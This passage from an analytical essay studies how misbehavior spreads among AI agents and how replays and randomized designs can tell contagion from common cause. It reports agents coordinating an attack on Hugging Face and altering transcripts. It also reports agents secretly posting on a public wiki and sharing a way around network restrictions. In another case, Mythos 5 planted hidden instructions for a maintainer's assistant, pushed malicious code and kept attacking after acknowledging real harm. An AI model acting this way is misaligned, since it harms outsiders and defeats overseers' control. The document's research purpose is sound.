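Sometimes an agent gave both explanations at once. The earlier agent that justified continuing with "peers doing it" had written "task impossible" just before that. The impossible task is a common cause, and the peers are an exposure. We can't tell from the sentence whether either alone would have led the agent to continue.

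Agents can also mistake contagion for a common cause. PHASEONE10841's message showed many other agents how to use messaging, but as agents arrived on the board, it concluded that many had discovered messaging at the same time. The mistake is understandable, since other agents had discovered messaging independently a few hours earlier.

### Why so many agents stopped at once

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped running at the same time. All eleven of the agents that the analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. Each agent had a limited budget, so the agents might have stopped because their budgets ran out.

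Wijk and colleagues think it more likely that some outside process killed the agents. That many budgets probably wouldn't run out at the same moment, and the investigators hadn't seen agents discussing any such deadline. The agents that stopped also included much of two batches that had started at different times. Equal time limits would have ended those batches at different times too. The inference is reasonable, but the investigators didn't examine the ends of the transcripts and don't know what the process was.

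Contagion can also make agents stop together. On the evening of July 9, several agents were trying the same risky experiment on their own systems when they all went silent, and another agent posted a warning on the board to stop. Seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning, while no other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four. The investigators didn't confirm that the experiment was responsible. If it was, these agents stopped because of an idea they got from the board.

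The mass exit also helps explain why activity fell sharply on July 12, before Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13. Some agents were losing interest because the attack had revealed little about the scorer, but many of the others had stopped running. A chart of messages alone could make the loss of interest look more widespread than it was.

### How reliable is the record?

The investigators tested whether they had the right transcripts by choosing 100 messages at random and looking for the exact action that had produced each one. They found it for 93 and identified a likely author for six more. In an earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion, they could find the author for only 3 of 15 sampled messages about the attack (OpenAI later found 6). The final set of about 1,300 transcripts probably covers a little over 90% of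 the activity on the board.

The transcripts didn't record when each action took place. Wijk and colleagues estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, for example in a reply from a web server. To test this method, they hid some of the known times and estimated them from the neighboring ones. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test works best where clock readings are close together, so errors may be larger elsewhere. The times are accurate enough to trace the growth of the attack over several hours. They are usually accurate enough to separate H3BLOSC's inbox and its copy, which are seven minutes apart, but not to tell which of two agents acted first within the same minute.

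GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check in the time they had. One of the analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. This is a particular concern because Sol was one of the models in the attack, and an analyst may share the blind spots of a subject that has the same weights.

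Agents had deliberately altered records in at least 96 of the transcripts, but all the alterations the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

Critics also objected to the terms of the review. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the policy researcher Peter Wildeford thought OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, noted that the investigators had access only at OpenAI's discretion. The review also didn't cover how the behavior arose in training. This was the most serious limit for telling contagion from a common cause, because any tendency the agents shared would probably have come from training.

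### The missing comparison group

OpenAI selected the main set of transcripts by searching for text that showed contact with the board. This works well for finding participants, but it leaves out the agents that never found the board. Tens of thousands of agents ran, so the participants were a small minority. We don't know how many of the others cheated, attacked Hugging Face on their own, or simply failed.

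Some evidence suggests that cheating didn't depend on the board. The same part of the package server held about 18.8 million entries that weren't messages. From a sample, Wijk and colleagues estimate that over 90% of these were related to cheating on hacking tasks. But one agent can create thousands of entries, so the board's participants may have created many of them.

An attack on Hugging Face is a much more specific act. Suppose OpenAI examined 1,000 agents that had impossible tasks but never saw the board, and none had attacked Hugging Face. The rate without exposure would then probably be below 0.3%, compared with 58% (700 out of 1,200) among participants. A fairer comparison would use agents that searched the package server but finished before anyone had posted there, as with the agents that searched for notes in the earlier example. Hugging Face's logs might also help. According to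 Steptoe, the company recovered about 17,600 agent actions. If some came from an agent that had never seen the board or anything copied from it, that would be a spontaneous case.

### The German wiki

On September 4, 2026, four researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had already used a public website in a similar way that spring. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts, most of them on DSEWiki, a German programming wiki that had received 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents posted under 3,700 names over six weeks, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own.

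The agents had to answer a series of timed questions by looking up facts on the web. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of more than 43 minutes, then 65 seconds for the next. OpenAI meant the agents only to read the web, but they found a way to post on the wiki, where they shared answers and asked which questions came next. An agent that learned the next question in advance could use the long break to prepare.

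An agent that knew the next question in advance may well have got it from another agent. But the researchers had only the wiki's text, not the agents' reasoning or a record of who had read each page, so they couldn't show that a particular agent used what another had posted.

On June 20, an agent posted a way around OpenAI's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another agent claimed to have used it successfully. noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*, a company blog post, argues from this exchange that such techniques spread faster than people can fix the weaknesses they exploit.

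A single pair of posts can't support such a broad claim. The 14-minute delay might be unusually short, and we don't know how many agents read the post or what fraction of them tried the technique. The only evidence that the technique worked is the second agent's own account. Two agents with the same weights, facing the same restrictions, could also have found the technique separately. An investigator could test for this by checking whether the second agent's post repeats some arbitrary detail from the first.

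Other changes on the wiki took much longer. The agents first managed to post on DSEWiki on May 24, but activity didn't surge until June 16, more than three weeks later. They then made about 13,000 edits in a week (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). Contagion could have caused the surge, but so could a decision by OpenAI to run more agents. The public data don't include the number of agents running each day, so we can't tell.

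The activity probably ended because OpenAI shut the agents down. Visitors with internet addresses linked to OpenAI first came to the wiki on June 21. The agents had edited it on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped abruptly on June 22, apart from a brief return in early July.

### How did the agents find the same wiki?

Nobody outside OpenAI knows why so many separate agents chose one obscure wiki. noze suggests the wiki was a focal point, a term from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two strangers who have to meet in a city but can't talk beforehand may both go to the most obvious place. Identical models might likewise find the same website obvious, which would be a common cause of their choices.

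The way the researchers found the wiki lends this some support. They asked Kimi K3, another company's model, what kinds of website an agent with read-only access could write to, and its suggestions included early wikis. When they asked for examples, it named the software DSEWiki is based on. A different model therefore arrived at the same kind of site without any contact with OpenAI's agents. But it didn't name DSEWiki, and other wikis use similar software.

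The agents may also have agreed less on which sites to try than it first seemed. One of the researchers told Fortune (2026) that the agents tried a variety of sites, and volunteers kept finding more, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

Willison also raises the possibility that OpenAI was training the agents at the time. If agents that used the wiki got better scores, training would have reinforced whatever had led them there, and later agents could have gone to the wiki without first having to find it. The updated weights would then be a common cause of the later agents' behavior. But the earlier agents would have caused the update, so this would also be contagion from earlier agents to later ones through training. The researchers don't know whether the task was part of training or testing, so this remains speculation.

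The same question arises over the letters "zz", which began nearly all the messages on the package server in July. On June 19, an agent on the wiki noticed a moderator deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup page beginning with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, considers this the origin of the prefix. Wijk and colleagues instead attribute the prefix to the agents' usual tool, which listed the server's entries in reverse alphabetical order, so "zz" put messages at the top. They add that PHASEONE10841 may have got the idea from an existing entry called "zzhacked".

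The match is weak evidence of a connection because both groups needed to control where their text appeared in a sorted list, and z is the natural letter to use. Collusion.wiki also concludes that the two groups of agents were probably distinct, though training could still have passed on a habit.

### Competing explanations

The jump in participation on July 11 shows that agents on the board changed what they were doing after a new message. But a typical agent might have ignored the same message, so the jump doesn't refute Anderson's suspicion that the agents that reached the board were already easy to sway.

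OpenAI's training may have made the agents more responsive to one another. Developers often want an agent to work with subagents, which take on parts of its task. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and that this could explain why the agents treated requests on the board as instructions. If so, the agents' susceptibility had a common cause in their training, but the plan to attack Hugging Face still spread from one agent to another by contagion. To test this, researchers would need to compare the model with a version that lacked the training, but OpenAI has withdrawn the main model from research use.

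Wu and colleagues at Tencent consider the agents' convergence on a shared meeting place unexplained. That seems right for the wiki, but the common package server explains much of the convergence in the July incident, because agents that searched the server for a way to cheat could come across the message board.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks the agents did as they were asked, and she is partly right. OpenAI had told the July agents to hack software and had turned off Sol's safeguards against hacking for the test. Most of the agents that joined the attack were trying to pass the test. But their instructions allowed them to exploit only one specified flaw in one target, and many of them recognized that Hugging Face was off limits. The wiki agents weren't doing a hacking task, which Mowshowitz takes as proof that a harmless assignment can lead to the same kind of behavior. Nolan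 reports that OpenAI classed the wiki incident as misalignment.

Even if Mitchell is right about what the agents were trying to do, they could have learned the method from one another. An agent trying only to finish its task may attack Hugging Face because another agent told it that the answer might be there.

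## Can replaying a run show whether exposure mattered?

Access logs may show that copy B read A's note and deleted its backups a minute later, but not what B would have done without the note. If the operator saved enough of B's state, they can restart B from just before it opened the notes file, with the note removed, and see whether B still deletes the backups.

A single rerun would reveal little, because B samples its output and may act differently each time. The operator therefore runs B several hundred times under each of three conditions. In the first, the notes file is exactly as B found it. In the second, A's note is missing. In the third, a harmless note of the same length replaces it, such as a reminder that the build server restarts at midnight. The operator then compares how often B deletes its backups across the three conditions.

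The unchanged arm checks the replay itself. If B never deletes its backups in 200 unchanged runs, either the original deletion was a rare accident or the operator has failed to restore something important. The harmless note is included because removing A's note leaves B with an empty file, which may lead it to look for help elsewhere. If B deletes its backups as often after the harmless note as after A's, the advice in A's note probably made no difference.

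B also has to write everything after the restart from scratch. If the operator instead cuts A's note from the finished transcript and asks the model for the next command, B's plan will still contain the words "clear the backups first", so B will probably delete the backups anyway. The same thing happens if B copied the advice into its own summary and the operator removes only A's note.

### The probability that the note was necessary

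Suppose B deletes its backups in 84 of 200 runs with A's note (42%), 12 of 200 without it (6%), and 14 of 200 with the harmless note (7%). The advice in A's note clearly makes deletion more likely. But the operator wants to know whether the advice caused the deletion that actually happened, and that run might have been one of the few in which B would have deleted its backups anyway.

As before, Y_B(1) and Y_B(0) record whether B would delete its backups with and without the note. We don't know how often both are 1, because no run takes place both with and without the note. But both can't be 1 more than 6% of the time, since Y_B(0) is 1 only 6% of the time. So the note must make the difference in at least 36% of cases:

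P(Y_B(1) = 1 and Y_B(0) = 0) ≥ 0.42 − 0.06 = 0.36

We know that B did delete its backups after reading the note, which happens 42% of the time. The probability that the note was necessary is therefore at least:

(0.42 − 0.06) / 0.42 ≈ 86%

Tian and Pearl (2000) derived this lower bound in *Probabilities of Causation*. Their upper bound is the smaller of 1 and 0.94/0.42, which is 1, so the probability lies between 86% and 100%. If the note never prevents a deletion, the probability is exactly 86%. The lower bound holds without that assumption, which the earlier figure of 11 in 12 relied on.

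The bound requires that the arms differ only in the note. If an operator runs one arm on Monday and another on Tuesday, the model's provider may change something overnight, so it's safer to alternate between them. The replayed B must also face the same odds as the original B did. The measured rates are only estimates, and with 200 runs per arm, the 95% confidence interval for the bound is about 75% to 92%.

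The note can have a high probability of necessity without being enough by itself, since B ignored it in 58% of the runs. The note may also matter when the lower bound is low. If B deleted its backups in 12% of runs with the note and 10% without it, the bound would be only 17%, but the true probability could be anywhere from 17% to 100%, because the note might cause some deletions and prevent others.

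If C had posted the same advice as A, the operator should also run an arm without either note.

### Why an exact replay is hard

Ideally, the operator could rerun B once, changing only the note. The obvious obstacle is sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software that serves the model picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so we might expect the same request to produce the same answer every time.

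In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The differences start with rounding. If a computer kept only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 would give 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first would give 8, and adding that to 1,000 would give 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

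A user who sends a model the same request twice may get two different answers, mainly because the load on the server varies, according to a Thinking Machines Lab passage that Willison quotes. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how many requests arrive. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that batch size affects how the software splits up long sums, and so the order in which it adds the numbers. Many engineers had blamed the processors in a graphics chip, which work in parallel and may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab found that the operations that would let this order change the answer are usually absent when a model generates text.

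The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With this batch-invariant software, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but in one speed test a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS has since built the method into SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a vendor's article about the same analysis, puts the slowdown at about 34%. An operator can use the method only when it controls the servers, so a customer who rents a model over the internet usually can't.

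Because of batching, A could cause B's deletion by the strict counterfactual test even if B has read nothing of A's. If A's requests make the server busier, B's sums may round differently, and B may choose another word as a result. But a busier server has no particular tendency to make agents delete backups, so the effect should largely average out over hundreds of runs.

### Keeping the luck the same

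Even with perfectly repeatable software, it isn't obvious what B would have done without the note. Removing the note changes the probability of every token B might write next. To keep the randomness the same, the operator has to decide how the original random draws apply to the new probabilities.

A common answer is Gumbel-max coupling. For each token i, with probability pᵢ, the software draws a random number gᵢ from a bell-like, lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution. It then picks the token with the largest value of:

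ln pᵢ + gᵢ

This selects each token with exactly its own probability. For the replay, the operator keeps every gᵢ and replaces pᵢ with pᵢ′, the token's probability without the note. Suppose token i won originally and token j wins in the replay. Then:

ln pᵢ + gᵢ ≥ ln pⱼ + gⱼ and ln pⱼ′ + gⱼ ≥ ln pᵢ′ + gᵢ

Adding these and canceling the random numbers gives pⱼ′/pⱼ ≥ pᵢ′/pᵢ. So B's choice can switch from i to j only if removing the note raised j's probability relative to i's. Oberst and Sontag (2019) argued for this property in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, and it seems reasonable. If removing the note makes "delete" less likely and "keep" more likely, it would be strange for a B that kept its backups with the note to delete them without it.

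But other couplings fit the same data. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat B's decision as a single choice, with a 42% chance of deletion with the note and 6% without it:

| How the two versions of B share their luck | Chance that B would have kept its backups without the note |
|---|---|
| Gumbel-max coupling | 86% |
| Separate random draws | 94% |
| Opposed random draws | 100% |

The last row could arise if one random number between 0 and 1 determined whether B deletes its backups. With the note, B deletes them if the number is below 0.42. Without the note, B deletes them if it is above 0.94. No number leads to deletion in both cases, so the note was necessary for every deletion that followed it. All three couplings give deletion rates of exactly 42% with the note and 6% without it, so replays can't show which coupling is correct, however many are run.

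SGLang's repeatable mode calculates its Gumbel noise from a recorded seed, so an operator could reuse that seed in a replay. But if the answer depended on the server's own sampling code, two companies serving identical weights with different code could reach different conclusions about the same deletion, for reasons unrelated to the note. Also, once B has written one extra word, the random draw for its 500th token applies to a different part of the sentence, so "the same luck" no longer means much. The range of 86–100% is a better answer than the result from any one coupling.

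### What else the operator has to restore

B's next step also depends on its tools, its files, the other agents and the date. A log of old tool results is enough only while B repeats its old commands. If B tries something new because the note is gone, the operator needs either a working copy of the original machine or a simulator that makes up a plausible result. Websites may have changed, and passwords may have expired. If B sends C a message it didn't send in the original run, somebody has to decide what C replies.

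The record of the Hugging Face attack is incomplete. Some agents' environments had reset, which erased recent activity from their transcripts and returned their memories to an earlier state, but the messages they had posted stayed on the board. In one altered transcript that Wijk and colleagues describe, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the result is "SPOOFTEST" because a hidden process had substituted a different command. Rerunning the visible command would give a different result from the one the agent saw.

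The investigators also couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI had withdrawn. OpenAI had encrypted the model, so in principle the company could decrypt it and run replays on an isolated system. GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced 122 of the transcripts, was available, but replays with it might reveal little about the main model.

### The replays of the Mythos 5 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had better material for its own incident of July 2026, in which agents attacked real people and organizations during a hacking test. UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of those 10 runs were among Mythos 5's 43, which leaves one among the other 79.

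In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). During the attack, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. The obvious explanation is that it attacked them because it thought they weren't real people.

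*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by restarting the agent just before it submitted the malicious code. Long-running agents periodically replace their older context with a summary, and the researchers edited that summary to include clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that nothing in the test network used the project. Mythos 5 then continued for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results of its commands. The researchers ran 25 replays with no clarifications, 25 with two, and so on up to all 16. In separate runs, they stopped the agent and asked it about the maintainer.

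After about four clarifications to the summary, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued the attack in only 3 of 25 replays. By Tian and Pearl's formula, at least 88% of the attacks in the replays with only the clarifications would not have continued if that section had been included. This figure is rough because each arm had only 25 runs.

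The result is also a reason not to rely on asking an agent what it would have done. Five other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also often continued the attack in situations where they said it would cause real harm. This gap between what models said and what they did depended partly on the wording of the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap remained clear for just three models, including Mythos 5.

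The replays start after Mythos 5 had opened a GitHub account on its third attempt and posted a fake bug report with hidden instructions for the maintainer's AI assistant. They therefore test what kept the attack going, which may differ from what started it. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the longer Mythos 5 pursued the attack, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated, although the results of its commands were mostly evidence against this. The clarifications might therefore have had more effect if the replays had started earlier. The researchers had also replaced misleading words such as "persona" in every arm, which left no unchanged arm for comparison.

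The replays don't measure contagion either. All 16 clarifications concerned the maintainer, the project and the limits of the task, and none removed the accounts that earlier agents had left behind. The institute could test the effect of those accounts by restarting a later agent just before it found them.

Järviniemi and colleagues provide some evidence on how often Mythos 5 attacks without such help. They put single agents into 100 new simulated hacking challenges, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Mythos 5 evidently doesn't need another agent's example, which favors a common cause in its weights and in tasks that leave it stuck. But finding working accounts may still make it attack more often or more effectively.

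### Models that notice the test

Some models can detect that a replay is a test. In the 100 challenges, GPT-6 Astra flagged its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident replays.

A model may misbehave more if it thinks nothing is real, and less if it thinks researchers are testing its values. The newest Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected a test of their values much more often, so we can't tell how much of the improvement would last outside the laboratory. Mythos 5 raised this suspicion in only 2% of runs, but it identified such a test 45% of the time when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for.

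If a model is equally suspicious in every arm, the comparison between arms may still be useful. But an edit that looks suspicious could make the model warier in some arms than in others. An agent may guess that somebody has altered a notes file if it has an obvious gap, or a summary if it contains repeated assurances that a stranger is real. The harmless note helps here too, since it gives the agent an ordinary-looking file.

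### Searching a run for the decisive step

So far, the operator has known which message to remove, but a long run with many agents may contain thousands of candidates. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary failures, where a team of agents gets a task wrong. They tested whether language models could read the logs and find the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2%.

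The system *DoVer* (2025) tests such guesses by replay. It proposes where a run went wrong, edits the message or plan at that point, and lets the agents continue. On two sets of failed runs, it turned 18–28% of the failures into successes and confirmed or refuted 30–60% of its guesses. Often, several different edits could each fix the same run, so no single step was decisive, just as several causes can each be necessary for an outbreak.

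For misbehavior, the operator can use the logs to shortlist messages, then replay the run, removing one message at a time. A single replay in which B keeps its backups proves little, because B keeps them in 58% of replays even with A's note in place. If the operator tries 100 messages, a few will probably seem to matter by luck, so the most promising ones need to be retested in new runs.

### From one agent to the whole outbreak

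Replaying B measures the effect of a note on one agent while the others' behavior stays fixed. Suppose ten copies form a chain in which each reads only the previous copy's notes. Replaying the second copy without the first copy's note may prevent one deletion, but removing that note in the real fleet could have prevented nine. Suppose instead that every copy reads a board with fifty notes recommending deletion. Removing any one note changes almost nothing, so an operator who tested them one by one might decide that they were all harmless, even though removing all fifty could have prevented most of the deletions.

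Small changes in the adoption rate can also have large effects on a fleet. In the earlier model of 1,000 agents, each misbehaving agent's note reached three readers. If the note persuades 40% of them, each case causes an average of 1.2 more, and an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 330 agents. If a warning lowers the rate to 30%, each case causes an average of 0.9 more, and there are about 40 cases in total. The warning would seem to prevent a quarter of the adoptions in single-agent replays, but it would prevent almost nine-tenths of the cases in the fleet.

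The operator also chose B because it misbehaved, so B may have been unusually easy to persuade. Replaying a random sample of readers, including those that ignored the note, would give a better estimate of adoption across the fleet. But that still leaves out how other agents would have responded, such as by starting another message board if PHASEONE10841 hadn't. Anderson makes the same point about safety tests, which mostly examine one agent at a time and so can't show how a group would develop. To estimate the size of the outbreak, an operator has to run entire fleets with and without the notes and count each fleet as a single result.

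## How would an experiment measure spread between agents?

Running entire fleets is expensive, so an operator might first try an ordinary randomized trial inside one fleet. Suppose 1,000 agents share a message board, and the operator gives a random half a note that recommends deleting their backups. The recipients post the advice on the board within minutes. By evening, 60% of each half have deleted their backups. The trial shows no difference between the halves, even though the note caused nearly all the deletions.

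An ordinary trial works only if each agent's behavior depends only on its own treatment. That condition fails here because the untreated half got the treatment, a note, secondhand. With this interference, agent B's behavior depends on which other agents received the note as well as on whether B did. With ten agents there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to hand out the note, and B might act differently under each one. No experiment can try them all, so researchers need a way to treat many of them as equivalent.

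### Randomizing in two stages

Hudgens and Halloran (2008) worked out a solution for vaccines, which can protect a vaccinated person's neighbors too. They assume partial interference, meaning that people affect others in their own group but nobody outside it. Researchers first randomly choose what proportion of each group to vaccinate, then randomly choose who in the group gets the vaccine.

For agents, the vaccine could be a warning about bad advice in shared notes. Let Ȳ(1; α) be the rate of misbehavior among warned agents in groups where a proportion α got the warning, and let Ȳ(0; α) be the rate among unwarned agents in the same groups. Jia, Boyer and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes*, write the effects of going from a proportion α to a higher proportion α′ as:

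Direct effect = Ȳ(0; α′) − Ȳ(1; α′)

Indirect effect = Ȳ(0; α) − Ȳ(0; α′)

Total effect = Ȳ(0; α) − Ȳ(1; α′) = direct effect + indirect effect

Suppose 50% of agents misbehave in groups where no agent gets a warning. In groups where half the agents get the warning, 30% of the unwarned agents and 6% of the warned ones misbehave. The direct effect is 24 percentage points (30 minus 6), the indirect effect is 20 (50 minus 30), and the total effect is 44 (50 minus 6). A trial in a single fleet with half its agents warned would measure only the direct effect, because its unwarned agents also misbehave less when they have fewer bad notes to read.

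The direct effect of protecting some agents can be larger than the overall effect. Researchers estimating how many deaths COVID-19 vaccines had prevented often treated the direct effect as a minimum, because protecting some people should also help the rest. Jia and colleagues simulated epidemics in which this assumption fails, for example when a disease becomes more contagious over time. A vaccine that only postpones some infections can then move them to a worse period. A warning that only postpones cheating until agents are short of time could do similar harm.

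Two-stage trials on people are rare because they are expensive and hard to justify. An operator of AI agents can create a new group by copying files, but still has to pay for the computing.

### When there are no separate groups

Agents on one big message board don't fall into isolated groups. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (Aronow and Samii, 2013) handles such cases with an exposure mapping, a rule that sorts the possible assignments into a few kinds of exposure. For an agent on a board, the rule might depend only on whether the agent received the note and whether any agent whose posts it reads received it. That reduces the 1,024 possibilities to four.

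For the rule to be correct, B must behave the same way under any two assignments that give it the same kind of exposure. The four-way rule fails if two notes are more persuasive than one, or if advice can reach B through an agent that B's contacts read. *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) compares this condition to the usual assumption of no interference, which is a very simple rule in which only an agent's own treatment counts.

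Even when the note is assigned at random, agents that read posts from more agents are more likely to be exposed to it indirectly. If each agent has a 50% chance of receiving the note, an agent that reads one other agent's posts has a 50% chance of indirect exposure, while an agent that reads five has a 97% chance. Heavy readers may also misbehave more for other reasons, which would bias a simple comparison of exposed and unexposed agents. Aronow and Samii correct for this bias by weighting each agent's outcome by one divided by the probability of that agent's exposure. In their simulations on real school friendships, a simple comparison of averages was so biased that its 95% confidence intervals for the effect of indirect exposure never contained the true value.

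They applied the method to an experiment in 56 American middle schools. Half the schools, chosen at random, hosted a program to reduce conflict between students. Within those schools, a random half of the eligible students attended meetings every two weeks. At the end of the year, the researchers asked students whether they had worn a wristband supporting the program. Hardly any eligible students in the other schools had. Compared with those students, wearing a wristband was about 30 percentage points more common among participants in the host schools, 15 points more common among non-participants with a participating friend, and 6 points more common among non-participants without one. The last figure could easily be due to chance, with a 95% confidence interval from −7 to 18.

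The 15 points show that the program reached students through their friends, but not how. A student might have worn a wristband because a friend wore one, or because the friend described the meetings. Aronow and Samii acknowledge that an exposure mapping can't separate the effect of a friend's treatment from the effect of the friend's resulting behavior. Only the effect of the behavior is contagion in Ogburn and VanderWeele's narrow sense.

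### Testing without a model of the network

The statistician Ronald Fisher's randomization test measures how often chance alone would produce a result as extreme as the one observed. If a treatment has no effect on any agent, each agent would have behaved the same way however the treatment was assigned. The investigator can therefore shuffle the assignments on paper, leave the outcomes as they are, and see how unusual the real result is.

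This doesn't work directly for contagion. The hypothesis to test is that other agents' notes don't affect B, but B's own note still might. If B received a note, we don't know what B would have done without it, so we can't shuffle B's assignment and keep B's outcome the same.

*Exact P-values for Network Interference* (Athey, Eckles and Imbens, 2015) proposes choosing some focal agents and using only their outcomes. The investigator keeps the focal agents' own assignments fixed and shuffles everyone else's. Suppose each of eight focal agents reads the posts of a different agent outside the focal set. Four of those eight authors received the note. All four of their readers deleted their backups, and none of the other four focal agents did. There are 70 ways to choose which four authors got the note, and only one produces a difference this large in this direction. The probability of getting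 this result by chance is therefore 1 in 70, or 1.4%. This figure doesn't depend on the size of the network or on any theory of how advice spreads.

A poor choice of focal agents can weaken the test but can't invalidate it. The test detects only the influence of non-focal agents on focal ones, as *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* explains, so in a study of households it makes sense to choose one focal member from each. *Conditional randomization tests of causal effects with interference between units* (2017) adds that when the question is about untreated people, including treated ones in the focal set is wasteful.

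Athey and colleagues also use the method to test whether influence stops at a certain distance in the network. An operator could adapt this test to look for hidden channels. If agents with no recorded connection to a note's recipients still behave differently depending on who received it, the operator's map of connections is missing a channel. The test shows only that there is an effect, so the operator would need another method to estimate its size.

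### An experiment on 61 million voters

On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million of its American users a message encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who had said they had voted. About 611,000 randomly chosen users saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, checked public records to see which of 6.3 million users had really voted.

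Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among users who saw the pictures than among those who saw no message. The version without pictures made no difference. To measure the spread, the researchers compared the friends of users who saw the full message with the friends of users who saw nothing. Each close friend who saw it raised a person's chance of voting by 0.224 percentage points. When the researchers kept the network but randomly reassigned the messages, 95% of the estimates fell between −0.181 and 0.174. The measured effect was only slightly above that range, but it was probably real. They estimated that the message produced 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends.

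The second estimate requires some extrapolation. About 98% of users saw the full message, so almost everyone in the control group had many friends who had seen it. The experiment therefore measures the effect of one friend fewer seeing the message, but not the effect of no friends seeing it. Multiplying the effect of one friend by about ten close friends assumes that the tenth friend matters as much as the first. A two-stage design would have left some separate communities without any messages.

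*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar experiment from 2012. The effect was smaller, at 0.10 points per close friend, and the paper estimates that the experiment produced 90,000 votes directly and 180,000 through friends. In both years, people may have followed their friends to the polls, or the friends may have passed on a reminder without voting themselves.

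### A design with 80 groups

Suppose an operator sets up 80 isolated groups, each with ten copies of one model, and gives them tasks drawn at random from the same pool. In half the groups, the channel between copies is open, so all ten read and write one notes file. In the other half, the channel is closed, and each copy gets a private file with the same name and instructions, so it can still write notes but no other copy reads them.

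The operator also picks two agents at random in every group. In half of the open groups and half of the closed ones, these two are seeds. Each seed starts with a history in which it has just cheated on its task and is about to write down how. In the remaining groups, the two agents start with an equally long history of honest work. The operator counts cheating only among the other eight agents in each group, because it set up the seeds' cheating itself.

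There are 20 groups, and so 160 unseeded agents, in each of the four conditions. The results might be:

| Channel | No seeds | Two seeds per group |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 8 of 160 cheated (5%) | 8 of 160 cheated (5%) |
| Open | 16 of 160 cheated (10%) | 56 of 160 cheated (35%) |

The 5% in closed groups without seeds is the rate of spontaneous onset. Opening the channel without adding seeds raises the rate by 5 points, which is the effect of the channel. Adding seeds to open groups raises it by another 25 points, which is the effect of the seeds' bad conduct on the other agents. In Hudgens and Halloran's terms, this is the indirect effect of going from no seeds to two in ten (with the sign reversed, because seeds do harm). Of the 56 agents that cheated in the last condition, about 8 would have cheated alone, about 8 cheated because of the channel, and about 40 cheated because of the seeds.

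The closed groups with seeds are a check on the isolation. A rate of 12% in these groups, instead of 5%, would probably have meant that the seeds were affecting the other agents by some route other than the notes file, such as a cache or a shared disk that the seeds had filled up.

The effect of the channel itself may include some contagion. If each of ten agents has a 5% chance of cheating spontaneously, about 40% of groups will contain at least one that does. If the group has an open channel, that agent's notes can persuade others. An open channel might also distract agents or make each one assume somebody else is checking the work. To separate these possibilities, the operator could filter descriptions of cheating out of some groups' notes and leave everything else in.

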